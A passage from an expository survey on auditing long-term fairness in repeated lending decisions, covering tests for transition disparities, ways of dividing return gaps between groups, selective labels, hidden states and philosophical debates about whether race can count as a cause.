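Massiani and colleagues compared their method with an earlier test that combines all the data into one statistic. Their method was better at finding the difference when the two datasets differed only in a region that the samples rarely covered. The margins with a mathematical guarantee are wide, so the method misses many real differences with them. In practice, Massiani and colleagues use narrower margins obtained by resampling the data, which performed well in their experiments but do not have the same guarantee.

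**Two groups can have the same average outcome but different spreads.** Suppose there are three credit bands, scored 0, 1 and 2, and everyone in groups A and B starts in the middle band. Members of B stay there, while half of A's members rise to the top band and half fall to the bottom. The average score next year is 1 in both groups, so the natural direct effect on the next state is zero. But if only the top band earns a reward, half of A's members will receive it next year and none of B's will.

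If the average reward in each state matches across groups, a difference in the spread of the *reward* does not change expected return, which depends only on those averages. Borrowers who dislike risk may still care about the spread. A difference in the spread of next states can change expected return, because moving up one band may gain much more or less than moving down one loses. With few bands, the auditor can avoid this problem by testing the probability of reaching each band separately. In the three-band example, the effect on the probability of reaching the top band is 0.5. The two-band example does not have this problem, because the share in High gives the whole distribution.

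For continuous outcomes, statisticians have developed tests of whether two groups have the same *conditional distribution*, meaning the same range of outcomes with the same probabilities among people in the same situation. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) presents two methods and names algorithmic fairness as one use. With the first, an auditor can adapt any existing test of whether a person's group gives further information about her outcome once her situation is known, because the conditional distributions are the same exactly when it does not. The second reweights one group so that its mix of situations matches the other's, then compares the groups directly.

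Lee and colleagues also proved that if the state is continuous, any test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every fair environment will also detect any given unfair one at most 5% of the time. The auditor therefore has to add an assumption, for example that people with nearly equal credit scores have nearly equal prospects. If the assumption is wrong, the test may raise too many false alarms or miss real disparities. The result does not apply when the state is one of a few credit bands, where many people share exactly the same state.

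Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, use flow matching, a generative AI technique in which a model learns to turn random noise gradually into realistic data. They prove that, under certain conditions, two groups have the same conditional distributions exactly when the same transformation works for both. Their simulations include groups that differ only in the variance of their outcomes, a difference that a comparison of averages would miss. Their test assumes independent observations, so it suits a single year's transitions better than a long record of the same borrowers.

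The test gives no weight to states that nobody visits, so it misses the disparity in World R in the first year. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a treatment works only if the patient also takes aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when treated. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero because it is calculated with the patient taking no aspirin, as they would without treatment, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero.

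In lending, the lender's own policy can keep people out of the states where the groups differ. Suppose the lender refuses everyone in Low, and a refusal leaves people where they are. If everyone starts in Low, nobody ever reaches High, and both natural direct effects are zero every year, in World T as well as World R. The lender could report zero effects for decades in an environment that would treat the groups differently as soon as the lender started approving loans.

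More powerful statistics do not solve this problem. Lee and colleagues assume that both groups appear across the same range of situations, because the groups can't be compared in a situation where only one appears. Massiani and colleagues argue that a test should never report a difference in a state without data unless prior assumptions connect that state to others. A lender that wants to know how low-band borrowers in each group would fare if approved has to approve some of them, find another lender that does, or rely on a model.

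## Dividing a long-run gap among its sources

A test for dynamics fairness can show that a disparity exists, but not how much of the return gap it explains. A return gap builds up over many years, and several disparities can contribute to it. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the gap, but they define "direct" and "indirect" differently. In World T, the gap is entirely indirect under one definition, while under another the direct part is larger than the whole gap.

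### Direct and indirect effects on the reward

The return is a discounted sum of yearly rewards, so the return gap is the discounted sum of yearly reward gaps. Deng and colleagues split each yearly gap by imagining a hybrid group whose members have group B's states and decisions but receive group A's rewards. The hybrid's average reward minus B's is the natural direct effect from the previous section, with B as the reference group. The rest of the gap, A's average reward minus the hybrid's, comes from differences in states and decisions. Deng and colleagues define the natural indirect effect (NIE) with the opposite sign, as the hybrid's average minus A's, so their Theorem 1 subtracts it:

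$$J_A - J_B = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\left(\text{NDE}_{B,A}(R_k) - \text{NIE}_{A,B}(R_k)\right).$$

In World R, both groups move between bands in the same way, so the hybrid gets what A gets and the indirect part is zero every year. The direct part each year is 0.5 times B's share in High. Over the whole future, a member of B expects to spend 1.667 discounted years in High, so the direct part totals $0.5 \times 1.667 = 0.833$, which is the entire gap.

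In World T, a year in High is worth the same to both groups, so the hybrid gets the same as B and the direct part is zero. A's members can expect 1.667 discounted years in High, and B's members 0.833. The difference, again 0.833, is entirely indirect.

The effects in the formula above carry a year index $k$, which Deng and colleagues drop in the last line of their proof, reasoning that the reward function does not change. But the effects still change as people move between states, as the yearly results in the previous section showed. An auditor of World R who followed the published notation literally and used one year's effect for every year would get a total of 0 from the first year's records and 1.25 from late ones. Calculating the effect separately for each year gives the correct total of 0.833.

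Deng and colleagues checked the split on a one-step model in which the reward is 1 or 0 and its probability follows a logistic curve. The two parts always added up to the total, as they must, because the proof only adds and subtracts the hybrid's reward. The sizes of the parts depended on the model's coefficient, which was the same for group, state and decision. With a coefficient of 0.1, the indirect part was about twice the direct part, as might be expected with two indirect factors and one direct one. With a coefficient of 3, the direct part was much larger. At the middle of the range they tested, their formulas give a direct part of 0.453 and an indirect part of 0.047, because changing the group's reward rule raises the probability of a reward from 50% to 95% and leaves little for the state and decision to add. If the state and decision changed first, they would account for 0.498 and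 the reward rule for only 0.002.

The indirect part covers every way in which the groups' states and decisions can differ. It is 0.833 in each of the last three cases below, for a different reason each time.

| Case | Direct part | Indirect part | Effect on next state, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World R: High is worth half as much to B | 0.833 | 0 | 0 |
| World T: B rises from Low more slowly | 0 | 0.833 | 0.15 |
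| Groups differ only in that half of A starts in High | 0 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Groups differ only in that the lender refuses 60% of B's low-band applicants | 0 | 0.833 | 0 |

As in the earlier example, the refusals in the last case cut B's chance of rising from Low to 0.10.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the indirect part cannot separate the environment's contribution from the decision-maker's, so they test the effect on the next state separately. In the table, only World T has a non-zero effect on the next state. If that effect and the direct effect on the reward are both truly absent, and the groups are in the same states now, any future gap must come from decisions. When a gap has several sources, a non-zero next-state effect shows that transitions are one of them, but not how much of the gap they cause.

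The split also depends on which group is the reference. Suppose B has both disadvantages, so its members rise with probability 0.10 and High is worth only 0.5 to them. B's return is then 0.417 and the gap is 1.25. With B as the reference group, the direct part is 0.417 and the indirect part is 0.833. With A as the reference, the direct part is 0.833 and the indirect part is 0.417. An auditor could therefore report that rewards cause either one third or two thirds of the gap, using the same theorem and data.

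### An upper bound with three terms

Chi and colleagues separate policies from states, but they do it with an upper bound. Write $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$ for the groups' state visitation distributions. Their Theorem 3.1 is then

$$|J_A - J_B| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{s,a}|R_A(s,a)-R_B(s,a)| + R_{\max} D_\pi + d_{\mathcal F}(\nu_A,\nu_B)\Big).$$

The first term is the largest difference in reward between the groups for any state and decision. In the second term, $D_\pi$ measures how differently the policy treats people from different groups who are in the same state. It adds up the differences in the probability of each decision in each state, then averages these sums over the states visited by whichever group gives the smaller average. Using $R_{\max}$, the largest possible reward, in this term means assuming that a different decision could reduce someone's reward by that much.

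The third term is an *integral probability metric*, a distance between two distributions. To calculate it, an analyst chooses a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that assign a value to each state. The distance is the largest difference between the groups' average values that any function in the class produces. The class must include the groups' own reward functions. If it contains only those, the distance in World T is the difference between the groups' discounted time in High, $\tfrac13 - \tfrac16 = \tfrac16$.

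The next table applies the bound to four cases, with each term already multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma) = 5$.

| Case | Actual gap | Reward term | Policy term | Visitation term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World T | 0.833 | 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| World R | 0.833 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Lender refuses 60% of B's low band | 0.833 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.833 | 4.833 |
| World T, but High is worth 2 to B | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.667 | 6.667 |

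In World T the bound equals the gap. In World R it is three times the gap, because it applies the difference of 0.5 to all of B's discounted time, although B spends only a third of that time in High.

The third case shows why the terms are not shares of the gap. The reward in this example depends only on the band, so refusing someone doesn't lower her reward this year. It lowers her later rewards by keeping her in Low, and the visitation term already counts that loss. The policy term adds another 4.0 for an immediate loss that doesn't occur. An auditor who read the terms as shares would attribute 83% of the bound to the policy and 17% to visitation, although the refusals caused the whole gap through visitation. The visitation term also has the same limitation as Deng and colleagues' indirect part, because it combines the effects of starting states, transitions and past decisions.

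In the fourth case, B's higher reward exactly offsets its slower climb. The terms can't be negative, so they add up even when the underlying disparities cancel out.

The bound still guarantees that the gap is small when all three terms are small, and Chi and colleagues use this fact to design algorithms. But the calculation has to include the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which Chi and colleagues omit in a remark about groups with equal rewards and policies. Without it, the bound for World T would be 0.167, well below the actual gap.

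Their proof divides the gap exactly before bounding it. It first swaps one group's rewards for the other's, then the policy, then the state visitation distribution, and records the change at each step. It then replaces each change with its largest possible value. Without that last step, the reward part in World R would be exactly 0.833. But the proof makes the swaps in one order, and a different order could give different parts.

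### How much of the gap comes from the lender's policy

Lear and Zhang divide a different gap and ask a different question about it, namely how much of it the lender's policy causes. They call the change in a person's qualifications the *qualification gain*. Gains must add up, so moving from band 1 to band 3 counts the same whether or not the person stops at band 2. A policy satisfies *qualification gain parity* if both groups have the same expected total gain.

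To find the policy's contribution, Lear and Zhang compare it with two imaginary policies. The first is a never-treat baseline, under which the lender refuses everyone. The second is a hybrid. People move between states as they do under the real policy, but the gain counted each year is what they could have expected if the lender had refused them that year. The comparison gives three parts for each group:

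- **Direct policy effect:** the gain under the real policy minus the gain under the hybrid. It covers what loans do for people in the year they get them.
- **Indirect policy effect:** the gain under the hybrid minus the gain under the baseline. It covers the effect of past loans on the states in which people now find themselves.
- **Spurious policy effect:** the gain under the baseline, which would occur without any loans.

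Subtracting one group's parts from the other's divides the gap between the groups.

This example covers the first two moves in World T, from year 1 to year 3, and counts a rise as a gain of 1 and a fall as a loss of 1. By year 3, 37.5% of A and 16.5% of B are in High, so the gap in total gain is 0.21. To divide this gap, an analyst has to know what would happen to people in Low if the lender refused them.

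| If the lender refuses someone in Low | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays there | 0.2475 | −0.0375 | 0 | 0.21 |
| She rises as often as with a loan | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the first row, loans help A's members more than B's, so the direct effect is larger than the whole gap. The indirect effect is slightly negative because earlier loans put more of A in High, from which people can fall. In the second row, loans make no difference, and the whole gap is spurious. The lender in World T approves everyone, so its records would be identical in both rows. It would need evidence about refused applicants to know whether its lending causes all of the gap or none of it.

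Lear and Zhang therefore use "direct" differently from Deng and colleagues, who use it for a difference in rewards between people in the same state. By that definition, World T has no direct effect. In Lear and Zhang's split, a transition disparity can produce a direct effect even when the lender treats everyone alike, as in the first row. If a rise counts the same for both groups, World R has no gap in qualification gain, because the groups move between bands in the same way. But Lear and Zhang let the gain function differ by group, so an analyst could count a rise as worth half as much to B.

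A group that starts behind also stays just as far behind when both groups gain equally. Lear and Zhang offer an extended measure that adds an imaginary year before the first real one. Both groups have the same distribution of qualifications in the imaginary year, so the difference that arises between it and the first real year counts as part of the gap.

Lear and Zhang tested their method in a simulated bank. A borrower's credit score rises one step if she repays and falls one step if she defaults. It may also drift up or down one step whether or not she gets a loan. Their gain function cubes the score so that a step near the top counts for more than one near the bottom, because they consider later progress harder.

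In Settings 1 and 2, the disadvantaged group starts with lower scores. One setting takes its repayment probabilities from a Home Credit dataset and the other from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. In Setting 3, the groups start equal, but the disadvantaged group's scores are more likely to drift down and less likely to drift up.

The comparison methods were all versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Plain PPO maximized only the bank's utility. A-PPO also penalized violations of equality of opportunity, and F-PPO-L penalized differences between the groups' score distributions. Lear and Zhang's PPO-C penalized the gap in qualification gain. Their second version, PPO-Cb, also penalized departures from benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have similar chances of getting one.

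Both new versions produced smaller gaps in qualification gain than the comparison methods, as expected, because only they were trained to reduce these gaps. PPO-C earned the bank about as much as the comparison methods. PPO-Cb tended to earn less, although in Setting 2 it made a respectable profit while A-PPO did poorly. With the extended measure, the new versions also brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the comparison methods did.

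Lear and Zhang also tracked the parts of the gap during training. The direct effect changed more than the indirect one, and they conclude that training is better at reducing a policy's immediate effects than its delayed ones. This is plausible, because a policy can immediately change who gets a loan, while the mix of credit scores changes only as people repay or default. Increasing the penalty for departing from benefit fairness reduced the direct effect further. Results varied so much between training runs that Lear and Zhang averaged over several. The finding also comes from one simulator, so it may not hold where a single loan sharply changes a borrower's prospects.

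Training cannot change the spurious effect, because that effect depends only on what happens without loans. In Setting 3, where the groups' scores drift differently, a policy can reach parity only if its loans create an opposite gap.

A lender that measures qualification by whether people would repay also faces the problem of selective labels, because it has no repayment records for the applicants it refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues studied what happens when the lender replaces those missing records with predictions. They proved that the measured gap in qualification between groups equals the true gap plus an error term. For each group, the refusal rate is multiplied by the average prediction error among its refused applicants, and the error term is the difference between these products.

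The errors can distort the gap even if they are the same size in both groups. In the first section's table of approvals, the lender refuses 20% of A and 60% of B, and 40% of refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender predicts 30% for both groups, the measured gap is 24 percentage points instead of the true 20, because more of B's figure consists of predictions. A policy can also appear to become fairer only because it refuses different applicants, which changes the prediction errors.

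### Swapping one group's inputs for the other's

An analyst with a model of both groups can divide the gap more simply. She runs the model with B's starting states, transitions and rewards, then replaces one of these inputs with A's and runs it again. The change in the return is that input's contribution. She keeps that replacement and does the same with the second input, then the third. The three contributions add up exactly to the gap and, unlike the terms of Chi and colleagues' bound, can be negative.

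This method has a long history in other fields. *Decomposing Current Mortality Differences Into Initial Differences and Differences in Trends* credits Kitagawa with the first method of this general kind in demography. Kitagawa's method split a difference in death rates into a part due to mortality at each age and a part due to the populations' age structures. Banks use replacement to explain changes in credit-loss forecasts. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, call it walk analysis and warn that the order of the replacements can materially change the results.

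Suppose B has three disadvantages. Its members rise from Low with probability 0.10 instead of 0.25, High is worth 0.5 to them instead of 1, and they all start in Low, while half of A starts in High. The lender still approves everyone, so swapping policies would change nothing. A's return is 2.5 and B's is 0.417, a gap of 2.083.

| Order of swaps | Rewards | Transitions | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
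| Rewards, transitions, start | 0.417 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Rewards, start, transitions | 0.417 | 0.625 | 1.042 |
| Transitions, rewards, start | 0.833 | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| Transitions, start, rewards | 1.250 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Start, rewards, transitions | 0.938 | 0.625 | 0.521 |
| Start, transitions, rewards | 1.250 | 0.313 | 0.521 |
| **Average** | **0.851** | **0.538** | **0.694** |

The share due to rewards ranges from 20% to 60%, depending on the order of the swaps. It is largest when rewards are swapped last, because a higher reward in High is worth more once B's members spend more time there. Transitions and starting states partly substitute for each other. People who start in High have less need to climb, so swapping the starting states reduces what faster climbing adds.

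The last row is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that it is the only division with these four properties: the parts add up to the total, the order does not matter, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and the parts scale and combine along with the outcome. When two inputs have an effect only together, each gets half of it. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the lending market makes it correct, so an auditor who reports the average should also give the range.

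Another option is to replace the inputs in causal order, which *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes as less computationally demanding than Shapley values. Here, starting states come before transitions, and rewards come last because they affect neither. This order attributes 60% of the gap to rewards, but only 20% if the analyst starts with A's inputs and replaces them with B's in the same order. She would therefore still have to justify which group she starts with.

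The number of model versions needed for the averaging doubles with each added input, so three inputs require eight versions and 20 require more than a million. Mei and Lin suggest grouping related inputs, which reduces the number of runs but can change the shares. They also point out that every mixed version has to make sense. If high fees both reduce what B's members gain from being in High and make them more likely to fall out of it, a version with A's rewards and B's transitions describes borrowers who pay low fees but default as if they paid high ones. In that case, the analyst should swap rewards and transitions together.

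Mixed versions may also need information that nobody has. If the lender refuses many of B's applicants but none of A's, combining B's policy with A's transitions requires knowing how A's applicants would fare if refused.

A lender that can pay for only one remedy needs each input's contribution when that input is swapped first, with B's other disadvantages still in place, rather than the average. Giving B's members either A's rewards or A's chances of moving would narrow the gap by 0.417, while giving them A's starting states would narrow it by 0.521. Changing the starting states is therefore the best single remedy here, even though rewards have the largest average share.

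## What the data can and cannot show

Every way of dividing the return gap relies on estimates of rewards and transition probabilities, which can be wrong however large the sample. An auditor who compares people in the same band after the same decision assumes that the band captures everything relevant about them. She also needs members of both groups to compare, and a clear idea of what it means to change someone's group.

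### Two levels hidden in one band

Suppose the Low band contains two kinds of applicant whom the lender's records don't distinguish, perhaps people with savings and people without. With a loan, someone in the better level rises to High with probability 0.30, and someone in the worse level with probability 0.05. These chances are the same for both groups. But 80% of A's members in Low are in the better level, compared with 20% of B's. In the first year, the shares that rise are

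$$A:\; 0.8\times0.30+0.2\times0.05=0.25, \qquad B:\; 0.2\times0.30+0.8\times0.05=0.10.$$

These are exactly the rates in World T. An auditor who knows only the bands would calculate an effect of 0.15 on the next state and report a transition disparity. If she also knew the levels, she would calculate an effect of zero and find a starting disparity instead.

Later records can reveal the mistake. If each person's level stays the same, those at the better level leave Low sooner, so the people who remain are increasingly from the worse level. The table shows the chance of rising for people who have never left Low.

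| Year | A, hidden levels | B, hidden levels | A, World T | B, World T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 8.9% | 25% | 10% |
| 6 | 16.6% | 6.3% | 25% | 10% |
| 11 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 25% | 10% |

More generally, an auditor can check whether a person's history still helps to predict their next move once their current band is known. A positive result isn't conclusive, because a long stay in Low might damage people's prospects. The check also fails if levels change quickly. Suppose everyone in Low got a new level each year, with members of A always having an 80% chance of the better level and members of B a 20% chance. The records would then match World T indefinitely. But the groups would differ in their chances of reaching the better level, which is a transition disparity in a finer set of states.

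The distinction affects the remedy. If levels are permanent, 47% of A and 24% of B are in High in the long run, so this starting disparity does not fade. A one-off grant that moved enough of B's members into the better level would close the gap permanently. Giving only B extra support after each loan could also close it, but B's members would then have better chances than A's members in the same level.

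Real credit data show signs of this problem. Valdrighi and colleagues used data on FICO scores, a common American credit score, for the lending simulator in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. In these data, Black borrowers repaid slightly less often than white borrowers in the same score class, perhaps because the score misses some social factors. In the simulator, a repayment raises the score and a default lowers it, so this difference becomes a transition disparity, whatever its real cause.

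### Unrecorded causes

In the hidden-level example, the mix of unrecorded levels differs between the groups. An unrecorded level can also mislead an auditor when both groups have the same mix, if it influences the lender's decisions. Suppose half of each group's low-band applicants are in the better level. The lender approves half of A's applicants at random. It approves only the better-level applicants from B, whom a loan officer identifies in an interview that leaves no record. Refused applicants stay in Low.

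Among approved applicants, 17.5% of A and 30% of B then rise. With B as the reference group, the formula gives

$$0.5\times(0.175-0.30)+0.5\times0=-0.0625,$$

and the auditor concludes that the environment favours B. In fact, the environment treats the groups alike, and the lender holds B to a higher standard. The same practice could hide a real disparity. If a loan lifted B's better-level borrowers with a probability of only 0.175, the estimated effect would be zero.

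An unrecorded factor can also determine who appears in the data. If people at the factor's worse level rarely apply when they belong to A but often apply when they belong to B, the applicants from A and B will differ in their mix of levels even if the full groups do not. Such problems are called selection bias. Valdrighi and colleagues cite an audit that found it in 85% of the benchmark datasets used in fairness research.

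*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that causal models whose unrecorded influences are unrelated, like the one behind the formula, often cannot produce the correct counterfactuals (the outcomes people would have had under different circumstances). Deng and colleagues leave partly hidden states to future work.

Unlike a permanent hidden level, a factor of this kind may be undetectable in the records. The auditor can still work out how strong it would have to be to explain the gap. If a hidden factor has two levels, the false gap it creates is the difference in rise probability between the levels, multiplied by the difference in the groups' shares in the better level. In the first example, this is $0.25\times0.6=0.15$. If the auditor had good reason to think the shares differed by no more than 20 percentage points, such a factor could explain at most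 0.05 of the gap, and at least 0.10 would remain. She has to get that limit from outside the lender's records, for instance from a survey of household savings.

### Comparisons with nobody on one side

The formula also requires *overlap*, which means that the auditor can observe both groups in the same states after the same decisions. With B as the reference group, she needs outcomes for members of A in every combination of band and decision that occurs among members of B, but not vice versa.

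Suppose everyone starts in Low in World T, and the lender approves all of A's applicants but only 40% of B's. Approved applicants rise with probability 0.25 in A and 0.10 in B, and refused members of B never rise. Nobody knows how often refused members of A would rise, because there are none. If that probability is $x$, the effect on the next state is

$$0.4\times(0.25-0.10)+0.6\times(x-0)=0.06+0.6x.$$

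Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the records show only that the effect is between 0.06 and 0.66. This establishes a disparity here, but not its size. The missing comparison is obvious in a table of bands and decisions, but easier to overlook when the auditor fits a smooth curve, because the curve gives an estimate for refused members of A even though none were used to fit it.

Overlap becomes harder to get as the auditor describes applicants in more detail. She could record savings to avoid the hidden-level problem, then add family wealth, neighbourhood and employment history. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 states, and many will contain members of only one group. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a philosophical version of this problem, raised by Tolbert. Race and socioeconomic status are so closely linked that there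 may be too few comparable people of different races. Tolbert takes this as a reason to doubt that race can count as a cause.

### Scores that stand in for qualification

The lender in Zhang and colleagues' model can't observe qualification, and even a very detailed credit score is only a proxy for it. Relying on a proxy can make a transition disparity appear where none exists.

Suppose 75% of group A is qualified but only 25% of group B, and that in both groups 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people have a high score. Then 92% of A's high scorers are qualified, compared with 57% of B's. Suppose also that in both groups, 90% of qualified people are still qualified a year later, and 10% of unqualified people have become qualified. An auditor who followed the high scorers would see 70% of A's scoring high again the next year, but only 53% of B's. This 17-point gap appears even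 though the two groups have identical chances of becoming or staying qualified.

Zhang and colleagues describe two cases from college admissions that an auditor would want to distinguish. In the first, test scores reflect qualification in the same way for all applicants, but richer applicants can afford more preparation after a rejection. More support for rejected applicants would address this transition disparity. In the second, both groups respond to decisions in the same way, but the test is biased against one of them, and a better test would address the problem.

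To tell them apart, the auditor needs information about qualification other than the score, such as later grades or loan repayments. Zhang and colleagues assume that the lender already knows how likely applicants in each group are to be qualified at each score, but note that in practice the lender would have to estimate this from data. Those data are repayment records, so the problem of selective labels arises again.

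### Learning about refused applicants

A lender can fill in missing repayment records with predictions, but the previous section showed that prediction errors can distort the measured gap between groups. In their May 2026 paper on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to limit this distortion. The true gap can't be larger than the measured gap plus the size of the error term, so a lender that wants a true gap of at most 5 percentage points can aim to keep the measured gap and the size of the error term below 2.5 points each. This holds for two of the three fairness measures they study; equality of opportunity needs stricter limits.

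The lender cannot directly observe its prediction errors for refused applicants, but it can estimate them from approved applicants by giving more weight to those who resemble the people it refuses. If it approves 20 of every 100 applicants of a certain kind, each of the 20 stands in for four refused applicants. If it approves only one, that person stands in for 99, and the estimate depends heavily on whether she repays. If it approves none, it has no estimate for that kind of applicant. The method therefore needs a different kind of overlap. Within each group, every kind of applicant the lender might refuse must have had some chance of approval, under the current policy or an earlier one.

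Valdrighi and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called SELLF, which adds two penalties to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Lear and Zhang also used. One penalty applies when the measured gap exceeds half the permitted gap. The other increases as refused applicants become less similar to approved ones. This second penalty encourages the lender to approve some riskier applicants and so gather evidence about people it would otherwise refuse.

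They tested SELLF in three simulated settings, with starting populations based on real data and transitions of their own design:

- **Lending:** applicants have one of ten credit scores. The fairness measure is equality of opportunity.
- **Bail:** a judge decides whether to release defendants, based on their age and number of prior offences. The measure is the difference between groups in how often the decision is correct.
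- **School admission:** a preparatory programme selects students for a Brazilian national exam. The measure is the difference in the groups' pass rates.

The comparison methods were plain PPO, two algorithms designed for long-term fairness (POCAR and ELBERT) and a general algorithm for learning under constraints (FOCOPS). When these methods needed outcomes to measure fairness, they used only those of accepted people. Another version of POCAR had access to everyone's outcomes. The permitted gap was 0.05, and the results are averages over ten runs.

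| Method | Lending: true gap | Lending: reward | Bail: true gap | School: true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| POCAR, all outcomes visible | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| SELLF with a cut-off | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

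In the lending setting, the methods that used only approved applicants left gaps of 0.30 or more. Equality of opportunity always appears to hold among approved applicants, so they had no measured gap to correct and behaved much like plain PPO. SELLF reduced the true gap to 0.03 according to the paper's table, or 0.05 according to its text. The lender earned less as a result, starting with 1,000 and finishing with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 under the methods that left the gap in place.

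The last row of the table tests the overlap condition. This version of SELLF refused everyone whose chance of approval was below 25%, so the lender might never learn about some kinds of applicant. It still performed well in lending and bail. In school admission, no method reached the 0.05 target, because students' starting positions and the simulated transitions influenced pass rates more than the programme's choices did.

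The second penalty needs careful tuning. In a separate lending experiment that measured the accuracy of decisions, low weights on this penalty left a difference between the measured and true gaps. The highest weight removed that difference but made the lender approve too many people and produced the largest true gap of any setting tested.

All of these results come from simulations in which the transitions stayed the same over time. A real lender learning this way would be experimenting on people, and a borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan may be worse off than if the lender had refused her. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that such learning may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences, and they suggest adapting the method to historical records.

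### Whether group membership can be a cause

Even with complete records, the meaning of the natural direct effect would remain in dispute. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that it makes little sense to imagine changing only someone's race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the model of discrimination in which researchers measure the "treatment effect" of race on otherwise identical people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal diagrams.

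Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize *modularity*, the assumption that a researcher can change one part of a causal diagram while everything else stays the same. In their example, attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, though a diagram might show them as its effects. If all Catholics abandoned these practices and beliefs, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, so it makes little sense to ask for the effect of Catholicism while holding them fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations *constitutive* rather than causal, in the way that two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it.

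Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. A causal analyst would hold department choice fixed to find the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category, and part of why sex discrimination is worse than an arbitrary dislike of a trait like attached earlobes. They therefore doubt that imagining admissions in a world without this association can settle whether Berkeley discriminated.

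Researchers who defend causal methods often point to experiments with job applications. In a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than similar résumés with Black-sounding names. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) interprets such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that they change a *signal* of race, not race itself. In his analogy, a researcher cannot turn a forged artwork into an original but can label an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. The experiment shows that authenticity affects the price, even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

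Mossé and colleagues think this reply concedes too little. If names, schools and neighbourhoods are partly what race consists of, they are not merely signals of it. They therefore describe race and its components at different levels, in separate causal models. A bird trained to peck at red objects will peck at a crimson one, and both crimson and red can correctly be called causes of the peck. Red is still a cause even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. Similarly, changing race would mean changing some of its components. This works well if different ways of making the change have similar effects. If replacing a name and replacing a university affect callbacks very differently, "the effect of race" is ambiguous.

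The two sides disagree less about what a researcher must decide before running a test. In one US case, an employer fired a man for being attracted to men. The Supreme Court's majority compared him with a woman attracted to men and concluded that he lost his job because of his sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women and concluded that he did not. Weinberger agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that facts about the individual cannot settle which comparison is right, and Mossé and colleagues also say that the choice is partly moral. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) accept that researchers can test for discrimination, but ask them to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

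An auditor of a lender faces the same choice in deciding what to include in the state. Suppose the two hidden levels in Low are having family wealth and lacking it. If she includes wealth in the state, the groups have the same chances of rising, and she reports a starting disparity. If she regards unequal family wealth as part of belonging to group B, holding it fixed removes some of what she set out to measure, and she has reason to report the full 15-point difference. With more data, she could estimate how much of the difference wealth accounts for, but the data would not determine which of the two figures to call the effect of group membership.

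## Choosing a fairness criterion that fits the cause

An auditor who has found a disparity still has to decide what the lender should make equal. Single-step tests don't help her much, because a lender that approves everyone passes all of them in both World T and World R. Researchers have proposed several criteria for repeated decisions, but the same policy often meets some and fails others. Which criterion is suitable depends largely on what caused the disparity.

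### Five criteria for repeated decisions

*Equal treatment in the same state*, which Deng and colleagues call fair decision, carries over from the single-step tests. It requires $\pi_A(a\mid s)=\pi_B(a\mid s)$ for every state and decision. It works best when the state records everything relevant and a loan helps both groups equally. It is also easy to check because it depends only on the lender's rule.

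The *equal states* criterion, which Deng and colleagues call fair state, requires the groups to end up with similar shares of people in each state. It suits cases where people care about the state itself, such as their health, and where a given state is worth the same to everyone.

*Return parity* requires $|J_A-J_B|\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the lender will tolerate. Among the policies that meet this limit, Chi and colleagues seek the one with the highest average return, weighted by group size. Return parity is the natural choice when the reward is a good measure of well-being and the total matters more than how people reach it.

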